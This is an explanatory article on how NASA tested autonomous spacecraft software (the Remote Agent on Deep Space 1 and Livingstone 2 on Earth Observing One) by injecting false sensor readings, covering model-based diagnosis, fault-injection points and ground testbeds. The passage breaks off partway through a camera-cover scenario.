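# Testing autonomous spacecraft software in flight with injected sensor faults

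## How a spacecraft runs itself and handles faults

Autonomous spacecraft software plans a spacecraft's work, carries out the plan and deals with faults without waiting for instructions from Earth. Engineers have tested such software in space with injected faults, which are false sensor readings that imitate a hardware failure. A real fault is a failure of hardware, software or communication, whether or not anyone planned for it. The two best-documented tests with injected faults were NASA experiments. In May 1999 a program called the Remote Agent commanded the probe Deep Space 1, and in 2004 and 2005 a diagnosis program called Livingstone 2 monitored the satellite Earth Observing One.

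### Flying by timed commands

For most spacecraft, people on the ground decide what the craft should do and send it a list of timed commands. The flight software, which runs on the spacecraft's computer and controls its hardware, issues each command at the set time. The spacecraft sends back telemetry, which is data about its own state, such as voltages, temperatures and switch positions.

Rabideau, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, describe this routine as ground teams practiced it on Earth Observing One, which photographs the Earth from an altitude of 705 kilometers. Scientists and engineers met weekly to choose the following week's images, because they could predict the orbit fairly well about a week ahead. Only one or two images fitted into each orbit. A mission planner then scheduled the turns that point the cameras, the spinning up and down of the wheels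 that make those turns, and the radio contacts that empty the image recorder, and resolved any conflicts by hand. The team sent up the detailed commands once a day, as late as was reasonable, because orbit predictions are more accurate a day ahead than a week ahead. After that, the sequence was hard to change, and photographing a new forest fire, for example, was typically not worth the risk of altering commands already on board.

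Contact with the ground is also patchy. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues report in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* that the spacecraft had about ten minutes of usable contact at a time, with about three hours between contacts. Spacecraft farther out also face an unavoidable signal delay. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes just as long. A spacecraft with a failing battery may not be able to wait that long, so it needs a way to act on its own.

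### Monitors, fault protection and safe mode

The simplest way for a spacecraft to handle faults is to follow a set of rules about sensor readings. A routine called a monitor turns raw sensor numbers into simple values that other software can use. For example, it turns a measured current of 0.3 amperes into "current is non-zero". The conventional on-board rules that detect trouble and put the spacecraft in a safe state are called fault protection. That state is often safe mode, in which the spacecraft runs only minimal operations and can wait for instructions from the ground.

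Hayden, Sweet and Shulman give the satellite's battery rule as an example in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. When the battery's state of charge drops below 85 percent, the software issues a warning. When it falls to between 30 and 70 percent, the software runs a stored series of commands that sheds electrical load and puts the satellite into safe mode. A backup rule runs on the power system's own processor. If battery voltage drops below 25.2 volts, this rule overwrites the state of charge with 50 percent, which triggers the first rule if it has not already fired. The satellite's ordinary fault protection therefore already included writing in a value that no sensor had measured in order to make another program react.

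Setting such limits requires compromise. A tight limit produces false alarms, while a loose one causes the software to miss real faults. Detection is only part of handling a fault, and engineers use the word coverage for the probability that the software handles a fault correctly, given that one has occurred.

Rules like the battery rule are easy to write and inspect, and operators can switch off any single rule that causes trouble. Hayden and colleagues, who were promoting a different method, also list the weaknesses of such rules. Each rule usually checks a single telemetry value, so one failed power supply can set off many alarms, none of which identifies the common cause. The rules cannot distinguish a broken part from a broken sensor.

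The drawback of safe mode is that the mission's work stops. According to Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, engineers have traditionally designed only critical sequences, such as the Cassini probe's entry into orbit around Saturn, to continue through a large number of faults. Doing the same for every phase of a mission takes too much analysis, so in less critical phases a fault usually means that the spacecraft waits for people on the ground to fix it. The Remote Agent was an attempt to make it practical for spacecraft to keep working through faults more often.

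### The parts of the Remote Agent

The Remote Agent consisted mainly of three programs. The planner turned goals into a schedule of activities. The executive carried out the schedule by issuing commands and checking their effect. The diagnosis engine, an early version of Livingstone, inferred which parts had failed by comparing readings with a model of the spacecraft. A smaller module, the mission manager, stored the goals and gave the planner the ones for the next few days.

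These programs differed from ordinary flight software in their use of models. Programmers of conventional software write rules that specify in advance what the computer should do in a given situation. The Remote Agent's programmers instead described how the spacecraft's parts connect, how each part behaves, and which activities cannot happen at the same time, and used general-purpose search algorithms to compute a response from these models. For a new mission, engineers would write new models and could keep the algorithms, although they also had to tune the planner's search to each model.

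The diagnosis engine's model listed the possible modes of every component. A power switch could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". The last five were fault modes, and "unknown" covered any behavior that fit none of the others. The engine searched for the most likely combination of component modes that was consistent with the sensor readings. Switch sensors also had fault modes, so a surprising reading could mean either a faulty switch or a healthy switch with a faulty sensor.

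After diagnosing a fault, the engine used the same model to find a repair, such as repeating a command or resetting a device, and the executive tried it while keeping the current plan. If no repairs were left to try, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken part.

None of these programs communicated with the flight software directly. The Remote Agent was written in Lisp and the flight software in C, and all messages between them passed through a program called the RAX Manager (RAX stands for Remote Agent Experiment), which Deep Space 1 had carried since launch. The manager relayed monitor values and planning information to the agent, and commands from the agent to the flight software. It could also start the agent and shut it off. While the agent was not running, the manager discarded any messages meant for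 it, so the other programs did not need to track whether it was on. This arrangement made the Remote Agent easy to add to an existing system, but it also meant that all the agent's evidence about the hardware came through the manager.

### From a goal to single commands

The list of goals for Deep Space 1 had two entries. One called for an hour of navigation work every day, and the other, as Bernard and colleagues quote it, was "Thrust the IPS engine for at most 12 hours". The ion propulsion system (IPS) uses electricity from the solar panels to expel charged gas, producing a very small force that it can keep up for months. The mission's managers set the 12-hour limit to make sure the probe stayed on course for an asteroid encounter in July 1999.

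To turn this goal into a schedule, the planner first queried the navigation software, which returned the total thrusting time and a thrust profile to follow. The planner then placed periods of thrusting on a timeline and looked up the requirements for each in its model. The engine had to be in standby immediately before and after thrusting. The spacecraft had to hold one fixed heading throughout the thrusting, though it could start holding that heading earlier and keep it longer. Thrusting also drew 2,416 watts, and the total power drawn by simultaneous activities could not exceed what the ground team expected from the solar panels.

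Meeting one requirement could create others. The spacecraft had to turn before it could hold a fixed heading, so the planner added the turn and got its duration from the attitude control software, which keeps the craft pointed. The model also ruled out taking pictures while the engine was on, so the planner had to schedule separate times for navigation images. When a choice led to a dead end, the planner went back and tried another. Producing a plan took between 50 and 90 minutes because the flight computer was slow and had other work to do.

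The finished plan contained activities such as "thrust at this level", with some slack in their timing, and the executive broke them down into commands as it went along. Its procedure for thrusting had branches:

- If the engine was in standby, the executive made sure that a supporting device had power, commanded the thrust level and waited for confirmation. Only then did it switch attitude control to the mode meant for thrusting.
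- If the engine was already thrusting, a single command to change the level was enough.
- In any other state the procedure ended in failure.

A separate activity in the plan ran a timer to stop the engine at the limit.

Meanwhile, the diagnosis engine received a copy of each command, used its model to predict what the monitors should report next, and compared the prediction with the actual readings. Its model of the ion engine had four healthy modes (standby, start-up, steady thrusting and shutdown) and fault modes that included "beam out" and "controller hung". If the readings fitted steady thrusting, it reported that mode to the executive. A conventional timed sequence might have sent much the same commands, but the autonomous software also checked the result of each one and could do something else when a check failed.

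### The two experiments

The Remote Agent Experiment took place between 17 and 21 May 1999, about seven months after Deep Space 1 left Earth. The Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, the autonomous navigation software, attitude control and a series of power switches. Within that scope, it could act on its own diagnoses, while the conventional flight software controlled the rest of the spacecraft. The team rehearsed scenarios, which were scripted runs with predetermined goals and injected faults, on testbeds before trying them in space. The testbeds were ground copies of the spacecraft's computer with real or simulated hardware attached.

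A different set of programs, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, controlled Earth Observing One, where it first ran in September 2003. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes the experiment as a means of detecting and responding to events of scientific interest. Its image analysis software looked for events such as floods and fresh lava. A planner called CASPER turned the resulting requests into a schedule, and an executive called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) checked each command against the satellite's current state before sending it. The experiment had no diagnosis engine until engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center added Livingstone 2, a rewritten version of the Deep Space 1 program. Livingstone 2 was uploaded to the satellite in early September 2004, and tests continued well into 2005.

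Livingstone 2's model covered only the satellite's two imaging instruments and its data recorder. The software ran alongside the planner and executive on the recorder's processor, which could execute only about 8 million instructions per second. SCL supplied it with commands and telemetry, but it did not receive commands from the ground or the satellite's main computer, so it could make sound predictions only while the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment was in control. The team built its tests around the sequence for taking one picture: setting the instruments to imaging mode, taking a dark calibration image, opening the covers, photographing the Earth, closing the covers, taking a second dark image, and returning to standby.

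Livingstone 2 also could not repair faults. Hayden and colleagues explain that recovery would have required a second copy of the program and much more complexity, for little gain on a satellite with few spare parts to switch to. The program sent its diagnoses to the ground and did not change the satellite's behavior. A wrong diagnosis on Earth Observing One could therefore only mislead the people reading the telemetry, whereas one on Deep Space 1 could change what the spacecraft did next.

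The main objective of the second experiment was to raise Livingstone 2's technology readiness level. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels* describes this scale, which rates a technology's maturity from 1, where research is just beginning, to 9. Another NASA chart with the same title defines the upper levels. Level 6 requires a model or prototype to work in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space. Level 7 is "System prototype demonstration in a space environment". At level 8 the actual system is complete and tests have qualified it for flight, and at level 9 it has been proven in successful mission operations.

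Livingstone 2 had already run on flight-like hardware with simulated data from the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental rocket plane. It had never flown, because NASA's work on the X-34 and a second vehicle, the X-37, ended before either could carry it. Hayden and colleagues aimed for level 7, so their main task was to get the software working in orbit. The definition of that level specifies where a prototype must run, but it doesn't require a diagnosis program to find a set number of faults or any of those faults to be real.

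## Why failures are simulated instead of awaited or caused

### A list of capabilities to show

NASA's readiness scale says where a prototype must run, but the managers of Deep Space 1 also wanted to know what it would do there. The probe carried 12 new technologies. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the project required formal validation objectives for each one, meaning a written list of things the technology had to do. The Remote Agent's list had 13 entries, divided among its three main programs:

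- The planner had to generate plans on board, produce plans back to back, reject low-priority goals that it could not achieve, accept changes of goals from the ground, and make a new plan after a failure.
- The executive had to accept low-level commands, start the planning process, carry out plans made on board or on the ground, recognize and respond to the failure of a plan, and maintain required conditions when something failed.
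- The diagnosis engine had to confirm that commands had worked, accept corrections from the ground to its record of the spacecraft's state, and detect, isolate and recover from failures.

The team could demonstrate most of the listed objectives by choosing suitable goals. For example, to make the planner reject a goal, they requested pictures of more asteroids than there was time to photograph. But a flight without failures would have left four objectives undemonstrated: replanning after a failure, responding to a failed plan, maintaining conditions despite failures, and diagnosing and repairing a failure. In Bernard and colleagues' version of the list, the replanning entry reads "replan following a simulated failure", so the objective itself includes the simulation.

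The Livingstone 2 team worked from a similar list of minimum success criteria. The program had to give several possible explanations of a fault and indicate how likely each was, revise them when new evidence arrived, and diagnose one component while others were still responding to commands. Hayden and colleagues required at least one scenario for each criterion. They also wrote one for each of the 15 fault modes in the model, so they needed 15 different faults on demand.

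### How long a real fault would take to arrive

Bernard and colleagues simulated failures because they "could not depend on failures occurring during the experiment". A rough calculation supports this reasoning. If a fault within the software's scope occurs once every five years (1,826 days) on average, and is equally likely at any time, the probability of at least one such fault in *t* days is 1 − exp(−*t*/1826). For six days, the longest run allowed for when the project planned the experiment, the probability is about 0.3 percent.

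The five-year figure is an assumption, but the conclusion would hardly change for a less reliable spacecraft. At one fault a year, the probability of seeing a fault in six days is 1.6 percent. For an even chance, faults would have to occur about every nine days, and few missions would survive that for long.

The Livingstone 2 team had 15 fault modes to test, so waiting for a single fault would not have been enough. Even if all 15 were equally likely and engineers could repair each fault before the next, it would take about 250 years on average to see every mode at least once. The wait is so long because, as more modes occur, each new fault is more likely to repeat an earlier one.

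Testers cannot schedule real faults. An anomaly put Deep Space 1 into safe mode on 6 May 1999, 11 days before the Remote Agent took control.

The Livingstone 2 team also tried waiting. After the first simulated failures, Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* reported that the software would next run for at least a week to see whether it could catch real ones. The wait eventually lasted at least 143 days, and Hayden and colleagues report that no real fault within the program's scope occurred in that time. On the five-year assumption, the chance of seeing one was about 7.5 percent. Long runs are still useful for counting false alarms, since any fault the program reports on healthy hardware is one, but they can't show whether the program misses real faults until something breaks.

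### Breaking hardware or switching it off

Deliberately causing a failure is risky because nobody can replace a broken part on a distant probe. A thruster valve that was really stuck closed could have interfered with Deep Space 1's asteroid encounter. On Earth Observing One, several of the faults in the model concerned the covers that protect the cameras. One of the satellite's ordinary fault protection rules trips if the satellite begins to turn toward the Sun with the covers open, because sunlight would damage the instruments. A cover that had really stuck open would have left them exposed to that danger for the rest of the mission. Even a fault that engineers can undo may take days to fix, and the Deep Space 1 team needed about a week to recover the spacecraft from its anomaly in May.

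Switching off a healthy part is gentler, but the managers of Deep Space 1 objected even to that. The original six-day scenario had the Remote Agent switch the camera off three times and make one other attempt, which a simulated fault would block. In March 1999, two months before the flight test, the project ruled out switching the camera off because of concerns about thermal effects. It also imposed the 12-hour limit on thrusting, down from about four days in the original scenario.

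The team responded with a two-day scenario using a fault they had already planned to simulate, a camera switch stuck on. They kept the fault active for the whole run so that the Remote Agent could never switch the camera off. Bernard and colleagues add that the software's models included the switch and its commands, but the Remote Agent did not actually issue those commands. The injected fault therefore forced the planner to replan and helped enforce the project's restriction.

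Because the fault stayed active throughout the two-day scenario, that scenario could not test the switch's return to normal operation. In the six-day scenario, the team would have removed the fault partway through and informed the diagnosis engine that the switch was working again, so the next plan could have used it normally.

Engineers can remove a simulated fault, so they can run many scenarios on the same spacecraft and start each from a healthy state. On Earth Observing One, the team changed only the telemetry needed to imitate each fault, so the scenarios did not damage the cameras or recorder. Engineers can also withdraw a simulated fault if the software responds badly to it, which they cannot do with a broken valve.

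Hayden and colleagues suggest a compromise between breaking hardware and simulating a fault. A few of the satellite's components had already developed faults, and engineers could add these components to the model and trigger the faults again. Livingstone 2 would then diagnose a real fault with a known cause, with less risk than breaking something new. This only works for existing faults that engineers can trigger at will. It also requires more modeling, and the one-year project had too few resources to develop its models as fully as the team wanted.

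### Knowing the right answer

Engineers can't judge whether a diagnosis is correct unless they know what actually broke. When a real fault occurs in space, they must work this out from telemetry, which is much the same evidence the software has, and they do not always succeed. During the Deep Space 1 experiment, a monitor value went missing on its way to the Remote Agent, and Bernard and colleagues had not determined the cause when they wrote their report.

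*The NASA Integrated Vehicle Health Management Technology Experiment for X-37* (Schwabacher, Samuels and Brownston) describes the same difficulty in tests on the ground. While preparing Livingstone 2 for the X-37 spaceplane, the team fed it random inputs equivalent to ten 21-day missions. They could check whether the program crashed or used too much memory, but not whether its diagnoses were right, because nobody knew the correct diagnosis for random inputs.

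To test accuracy, the team wrote 28 scenarios by hand, using the commands and readings they expected in normal and failed operation. The program gave the diagnosis they believed was correct every time. But engineers at Boeing, which was developing the vehicle with NASA, had not confirmed that the scenarios were realistic or the diagnoses correct, and had given the team little feedback on the model. The perfect score therefore shows only that the model agreed with the scenarios, both of which relied on the team's assumptions about the vehicle. Testers who simulate a fault always have an answer to compare with the software's, but the comparison is reliable only if they know how the real fault would look.

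### Causing faults on a ground rig

On the ground, engineers can break things and then fix them. *Advanced Diagnostics and Prognostics Testbed* (Poll, Patterson-Hine and colleagues, 2007) describes ADAPT, a laboratory power system that NASA's Ames Research Center built to test diagnosis programs. Its batteries, relays and circuit breakers supply electricity to a set of loads, much as a spacecraft's power system would. Like the Remote Agent team, Poll and colleagues insert faults because real ones are too improbable. One operator, the "User", runs the system. A second, the "Antagonist", injects faults without telling the User, and a third records what happens and can call an emergency stop.

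*Benchmarking Diagnostic Algorithms on an Electrical Power System Testbed* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues) lists three ways of producing a fault on the testbed. Operators can cause one by hand, such as by tripping a circuit breaker or partly closing a valve to reduce the flow of water through a pump. They can cause one in software by blocking commands, sending unwanted commands or altering sensor data. They can also install a part that is already broken, such as a blown light bulb, although the study did not use this method. NASA's description of the recorded data also mentions disconnecting power sources and loads.

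Physical faults have an advantage over false readings because the equipment itself produces the symptoms. On ADAPT, sensor noise increases as more loads are switched on. The inverter, which converts the batteries' direct current to alternating current, takes a few seconds to deliver power, and some devices draw a surge of current when they start. An engineer who makes up a false reading must know about these effects and decide which to imitate. Poll and colleagues built a physical system partly to expose problems people might disregard in simulations and smaller experiments.

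A ground rig also produces faults quickly. For the full version of ADAPT, Kurtoglu and colleagues used 120 test scenarios of about four minutes each. Forty had no fault and the other 80 had one, two or three, for a total of 130 faults in about eight hours of data. A spacecraft that had one fault every five years would take 650 years to produce that many.

Because the testers know which fault they injected and when, they can also score mistakes by their consequences. The PHM Society's *Second International Diagnostic Competition (DXC’10) Industrial Track Diagnostic Problem Descriptions* (2010) did this for an imaginary unmanned aircraft powered by part of ADAPT. Each diagnosis program had to recommend whether to abort the mission. The penalty was zero for a correct recommendation, the value of the mission for a needless abort, and the value of both the mission and the aircraft for failing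 to abort when necessary. A missed fault could therefore count for much more than a false alarm, as it often would in practice, and a wrong diagnosis that led to the right decision carried no penalty.

Such tests leave out much of what a flight involves. ADAPT is made of low-cost commercial components and sits in a laboratory, so a program that works there may still not run on a spacecraft's slow processor alongside the flight software. Kurtoglu and colleagues also gave developers a catalog of the possible fault types in advance, so they did not test how a program would handle a type of fault its developers had never considered.

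### Replaying recorded data

Another option is to record the readings from a fault and play them back to the software later. Kurtoglu and colleagues ran their comparison this way, delivering archived commands and sensor values with their original timing so that every program received the same data. Engineers could do the same with telemetry from a real spacecraft failure once investigators had established the cause. This would test the software on a real fault without risking any hardware, and engineers could check its diagnosis against the known cause.

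The main weakness of a recording is that it does not react to what the software does. If the software switches to a backup device, the recorded readings continue as if it had not. In the second problem set in the 2010 competition, programs recommended actions to restore power to critical equipment, and the organizers scored these recommendations without carrying them out. Replay would therefore suit a program that only reports its diagnoses, as Livingstone 2 did on Earth Observing One, but it would be a poor test of the Remote Agent, which acted on its diagnoses.

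Suitable recordings can also be hard to find, particularly for a new vehicle. Schwabacher and colleagues had no simulated data from Boeing for debugging their X-37 model, and received only a few signals from two other experimental vehicles. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) describes a more recent project that used machine learning to detect developing faults in satellites and identify their causes. The problems it lists include a lack of operational data detailed enough to train such programs on the ground. It adds that before a mission begins, engineers may not be able to test or simulate every situation the satellite will meet.

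### Real and perceived risk

The Remote Agent team had another reason for wanting faults to occur on cue. Nayak and colleagues say the experiment's main goals were to demonstrate autonomy and, equally important, to familiarize spacecraft engineers with the approach and reduce the risk, "both real and perceived", of using it on future missions. Poll and colleagues say that people developing diagnosis programs may find project managers reluctant to consider techniques with little flight experience. The Remote Agent team designed a 12-hour scenario mainly to build the project's confidence before the longer run. It had a plan made on the ground, no use of the ion engine and one simulated sensor failure.

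One could object that these tests persuade people rather than measure the software's reliability. The team chose the faults, knew how the software should respond and rehearsed the scenarios on the ground. Seeing the same responses in space might reassure a manager without revealing much about how the software would handle other faults. Some of Nayak and colleagues' evidence is open to this objection. For example, they note that the project readily accepted a new scenario at short notice, which is evidence of the managers' trust in the software and only indirectly of its reliability.

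Nayak and colleagues describe a three-part approach to reducing risk. First, they integrated the Remote Agent with real flight software, which showed what interfaces it needed and how it performed. Second, to address the worry that the software would invent untested sequences of commands, they tested it in layers, running many variations on simple simulators and a few on equipment similar to the real spacecraft. Third, they worked closely with the ground operators, who could see what such a system offered and what it cost to run.

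The first part is a good answer, because integration could have failed in measurable ways. The project had allotted the Remote Agent 32 megabytes of memory before anyone knew whether it would fit, and the team had to cut the program down until its peak use in testing was about 29. The flight also exposed software faults that the ground tests had missed, so it did more than demonstrate something already known to work. The second part is a weaker defense of injecting faults in space, because the ground tests supplied the variety of faults. Much of the objection still holds for the injected faults. The flight showed that the software could carry out a few rehearsed responses while running a real spacecraft, but it added little to what the team knew about the range of faults the software could diagnose.

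## How a false reading is inserted and what the software does with it

A sensor reading passes through several devices and programs before it affects a decision. An injected fault tests only the ones that handle the false reading after it is inserted, so testers have to choose where to insert it as well as which fault to imitate.

### From sensor to decision

Deep Space 1's camera power switch shows the usual path of a sensor reading. One sensor detected whether the switch was on or off, and a current sensor indicated this indirectly. An interface called a remote terminal sent the readings over the 1553 bus, the data link between the flight computer and the spacecraft's devices. Flight software collected them, and monitors reduced them to simple terms such as "on" or "current is non-zero". The RAX Manager passed these terms to the diagnosis engine, which inferred the switch's mode and reported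 it to the executive. The executive then continued with the plan, tried a repair or requested a new plan.

Earth Observing One used a similar chain with more software in the middle. Its main computer controlled the data bus, and SCL took telemetry from the bus and stored it in a database. Whenever a command went out or a new reading came in, the database notified Livingstone 2 through two small linking programs. Most of the readings in Livingstone 2's model were already simple status values, such as "enabled" or "disabled", so they needed little conversion.

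### Where a false value can enter

The later a false value enters this chain, the less of the system it tests.

| Where the false value enters | What it exercises | What it bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, for example a signal forced onto a circuit's pin | Everything from that circuit onward | The wear or damage that would cause a real failure |
| Data bus, as a missing or altered message | The software that reads the bus, the monitors and everything after them | The sensor and the device's own electronics |
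| Raw sensor data supplied to the monitors | The monitors, the diagnosis and any response | The sensor, the bus and the software that collects readings |
| Monitor output | The link to the autonomous software, the diagnosis and any response | Everything up to and including the monitor |
| A file of commands and readings supplied to the diagnosis engine | The model and the search for a diagnosis | The spacecraft, the timing of its messages and any response |

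In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) used their tool, MESSALINE, to inject faults at the pins of circuits in a prototype. They tested part of a computer system for railway signaling and a communication system designed to keep working despite faults. The method needs physical access to the circuits, so it suits a ground prototype much better than a spacecraft in flight.

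*Propulsion IVHM Technology Experiment Overview*, by Meyer, Cannon and colleagues, describes the ground test of Livingstone 2 on the X-34's propulsion system. Nobody had tested that propulsion system as a whole, so the team simulated its raw sensor data. They calculated the pressures and temperatures that would follow a failure such as a valve sticking closed, added random noise, and sent the result to the monitors every 80 milliseconds.

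In this test, the monitors averaged successive readings to suppress the noise and then sorted each value into a band. They moved a sensor to a new band only after a certain number of its recent values had fallen in that band. They also calculated how fast values were changing and compared pairs of redundant sensors. An error in any of these steps could have hidden a fault or produced a false alarm before the diagnosis engine received anything.

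The Remote Agent team inserted its faults one step later. Bernard and colleagues describe this as "injecting false monitor readings consistent with the failures". The diagnosis engine therefore received a clean value such as "on", and the test did not check whether a monitor would have extracted that value from noisy data. An advantage of inserting the fault this late was that programs that did not depend on the altered monitor values could keep using true readings. For instance, the Remote Agent could receive a report of a pointing error without attitude control losing track of the spacecraft's orientation.

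The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is an example of a failure in the part of the chain that this method bypasses. According to Hayden and colleagues, the likely cause was that brief signals from the landing sensors led a monitor to report touchdown, and the flight software shut off the descent engine too early. Testers who wrote a false "touchdown" into the monitor's output could have learned how the rest of the software would respond, but not that a brief signal was enough to produce the false report.

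In *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*, Hayden, Sweet and Christa describe how the Livingstone 2 team first ran the diagnosis engine by itself in Stanley, the graphical program they used to build the model. They fed it each scenario as a sequence of commands and readings, so these runs tested little besides the model and the search. The team then repeated the scenarios on testbeds where a "virtual satellite" program simulated the hardware and the readings travelled over a real data bus. Most scenarios took about three hours there and required more than 2,000 keystrokes, until the team wrote scripts to enter the commands.

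Testers can also bypass diagnosis. Ground operators could send Deep Space 1's diagnosis engine a command that changed its record of a component's state. Recording a healthy part as broken would test how the executive and planner used that information, but not whether the engine could diagnose the fault itself.

### Faults, activations, readouts and measures

Arlat and colleagues' work also provided a standard way of describing fault-injection experiments. Benso, Rebaudengo and Reorda (1999), who built a fault-injection system for embedded computers, call it the FARM model, after the initials of its four parts:

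- **Faults** are the failures that testers inject.
- **Activations** are the inputs and tasks that keep the system busy during the test.
- **Readouts** are the records that testers collect of how the system behaved.
- **Measures** are the results that testers calculate from the readouts, such as an estimate of coverage.

Separating faults from activations is useful because a fault may have no effect until the system uses the broken part. A camera cover jammed shut produces normal readings while it is supposed to be shut. If a tester injects this fault but never commands the cover to open, the software will not respond, even if it could have diagnosed the fault correctly.

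In the Earth Observing One experiment, the faults were the 15 fault modes in the model. The activation was nearly always the sequence of commands for taking one picture, which kept the scenarios simple but limited each fault to one kind of activity. The readouts were log files and telemetry listing every mode change and diagnosis, and the measure was whether each diagnosis met two success criteria.

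The Remote Agent's activations were more varied because its goals included navigation pictures, turns and, in the longer scenarios, thrusting with the ion engine. Its readouts covered planning progress, the start and finish of each activity, and the current diagnosis of each device. These readouts had to fit into an average of 10 bits per second. The team then judged the result against the written list of objectives.

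### The diagnosis rule

Both versions of Livingstone applied the same rule to true and false readings. Each candidate assigned one mode, working or failed, to every part in the model. The engine kept only the candidates consistent with the model, the commands sent and the readings received, and ranked them by likelihood.

Checking every assignment of modes would take far too long. Deep Space 1's model had 12 power switches with seven modes each, which alone allow almost 14 billion combinations. So the engine starts from the expected modes and predicts the readings. If a reading contradicts the prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind that prediction must be wrong. The engine groups those assumptions into a set called a conflict, then searches for explanations that change at least one of them, trying the most likely changes first. This method is called conflict-directed best-first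 search.

Suppose the executive turns a switch off and the monitors still report a current. The prediction of zero current depended on the switch having responded and the current sensor being healthy. It did not depend on a thruster valve, so the engine does not need to consider the valve's fault modes.

Livingstone 2 gave each possible fault a rank, a rough stand-in for its probability, with lower ranks for more likely faults. In the first test on the satellite, each faulty component had a rank of 1, so a candidate explanation with two faulty components had a total rank of 2. Adding ranks works much like multiplying small probabilities. If two independent faults each have a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of both is one in a million, so an explanation with a single fault normally comes first.

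In one of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios, a valve feeding liquid oxygen to the engine stuck closed. A failure of the pilot valve that operated it would have produced the same readings. Livingstone 2 listed both faults with equal rank because the propulsion system had too few sensors to distinguish them.

The "unknown" fault mode lets the engine report that a part has failed even when engineers have not described the failure. But this mode permits any behavior, so later readings cannot rule it out. It also gives the executive little help in choosing a repair.

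The diagnosis engine can report a fault that does not exist if it compares readings with its prediction too soon after a command. A camera cover, for example, takes time to move, and the reading of its position takes time to reach the engine. In the X-34 test, an interface program held readings back until a timer for each command had run out. Hayden and colleagues found this approach too complicated for Earth Observing One, because the interface needed its own list of which commands affected which readings, and overlapping commands made it hard to decide when to release the readings.

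The model itself included the waiting period. Between "closed" and "open", it had a mode called "opening", in which no reading from the cover's sensors caused a conflict. When the timer ran out, the cover's mode changed to "open" and the model again made a definite prediction. The software could still diagnose other components in the meantime. A false reading about the cover therefore had no effect unless it lasted until the timer ran out.

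### The Remote Agent's four faults

The four faults designed for the Remote Agent were a wrong status reading for a switch on the power bus, a camera switch stuck on, a device that stopped communicating over the data bus, and a thruster stuck closed.

The team triggered the injected faults with scripts that the planner placed in the schedule. The planner's model had a timeline called "Special Activities", which represented a script as something to run at a certain time. The model did not include the script's effect, so the planner could not allow for the failure in advance. The executive, which carried out the plan, could therefore set off a fault and later have to respond to it without any information connecting the two. Putting the scripts in the plan also let the team time a fault to coincide with a particular activity, even though the planner chose the exact schedule on board.

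Suppose testers inject a reading of "off" for a switch that is on. If the current is normal for a switch that is on, a failed position sensor would explain both readings, while a failed switch would explain them only if the current sensor had also failed. The single sensor fault is more likely, so the software should ignore the position sensor and continue with the plan. No command can repair the sensor, so the fault lasts until the testers withdraw the false reading or the run ends.

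In the stuck camera switch fault, the monitors kept reporting that the camera was on after the plan called for turning it off. An electrical current reading consistent with a powered camera would support that report. The diagnosis engine first suggested repeating the command. The readings had to stay the same after each attempt until the engine classified the switch as permanently stuck. The executive then abandoned the plan, and the planner made a new one that left the camera on.

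In the flight version of this fault, the project had prohibited the Remote Agent from turning the camera off, so the real switch never received the command. The camera was still on, so the simulated reading matched the switch's true position. The reading was misleading only because it implied that the switch had received the command and failed to respond.

In the six-day scenario, ending the fault probably required both withdrawing the false reading and sending the diagnosis engine the planned message that the switch was working again. The new plan kept the camera on, so a repaired switch and a stuck one would both have read "on", and the engine could not have detected the repair from the readings alone.

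In one test, the false reading indicated that a device on the bus had stopped communicating with the flight computer. If the other devices were still communicating, a failure in that device's remote terminal was a better explanation than a failure of the bus controller, which would affect them all. The Remote Agent could reset only the remote terminal of the Power Actuation and Switching Module, so an injected fault that called for a reset had to involve that unit. After the reset, communication resumed and the original plan could continue.

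This fault shows why a simulation has to respond correctly to a repair. The model contained one fault mode that a reset would fix and another that required turning the device off and on again. In both modes the device first stops responding, so only the result of a reset can distinguish them. If the false reading had continued after the reset, the evidence would have indicated the more serious fault. If it had disappeared before the reset, the device would have seemed to recover by itself, and the test would not have shown that the software could repair it.

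The repair must also be safe for healthy hardware, because the part that receives the command is working normally. Bernard and colleagues give an example of a repair with a side effect. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that pointed the ion engine shared its control electronics with the one that turned the solar panels. Turning those electronics off and on to restore communication with the engine's mechanism would temporarily interrupt control of the panels, even if the fault were simulated.

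**Thruster stuck closed.** The model included eight small thrusters, each with its own valve, but no sensors that reported the valves' positions. The engine therefore had to infer this fault from a report that the spacecraft was pointing in the wrong direction. The model listed the direction in which each thruster turned the spacecraft, so the engine could use the direction of the error to narrow down the cause. It concluded that one of a particular pair of valves had stuck closed, but could not determine which.

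Attitude control could use the thrusters in more than one combination, and switching combinations would compensate for either valve, so the executive could act without knowing which one was stuck. The false pointing error had to disappear after the switch, as it would after a successful response. The simulated valve was still stuck, because the response had worked around the fault without repairing it.

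For all four faults, the testers had to alter every reading that the real failure would have changed, or at least every one the model used. Any of these readings they missed would count as evidence against the intended diagnosis.

### A cover that seems not to open

One of Hayden and colleagues' scenarios on Earth Observing One shows how a diagnosis can change as more readings arrive. It concerned the cover of the Advanced Land Imager, one of the satellite's two imaging instruments. The cover acts as a lens cap and has two position sensors, one reporting whether it is fully open and the other whether it is fully closed. In the scenario, the open-position sensor reported "not fully open" throughout.

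| Stage | Actual cover position | Open-position sensor | Closed-position sensor | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the command to open | Closed | "Not fully open" | "Fully closed" | No fault needed |
| After the command to open | Open | "Not fully open" (false) | "Not fully closed" | Open-position sensor failed, or cover stuck partway |
| After the command to close | Closed | "Not fully open" | "Fully closed" | Open-position sensor failed |

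The inserted value was true at first because the cover was closed. Both sensor readings matched the model, so Livingstone 2 reported no fault. The command to open the cover activated the fault. Once the time allowed for opening had passed, the model predicted "fully open", and the inserted value contradicted that prediction.

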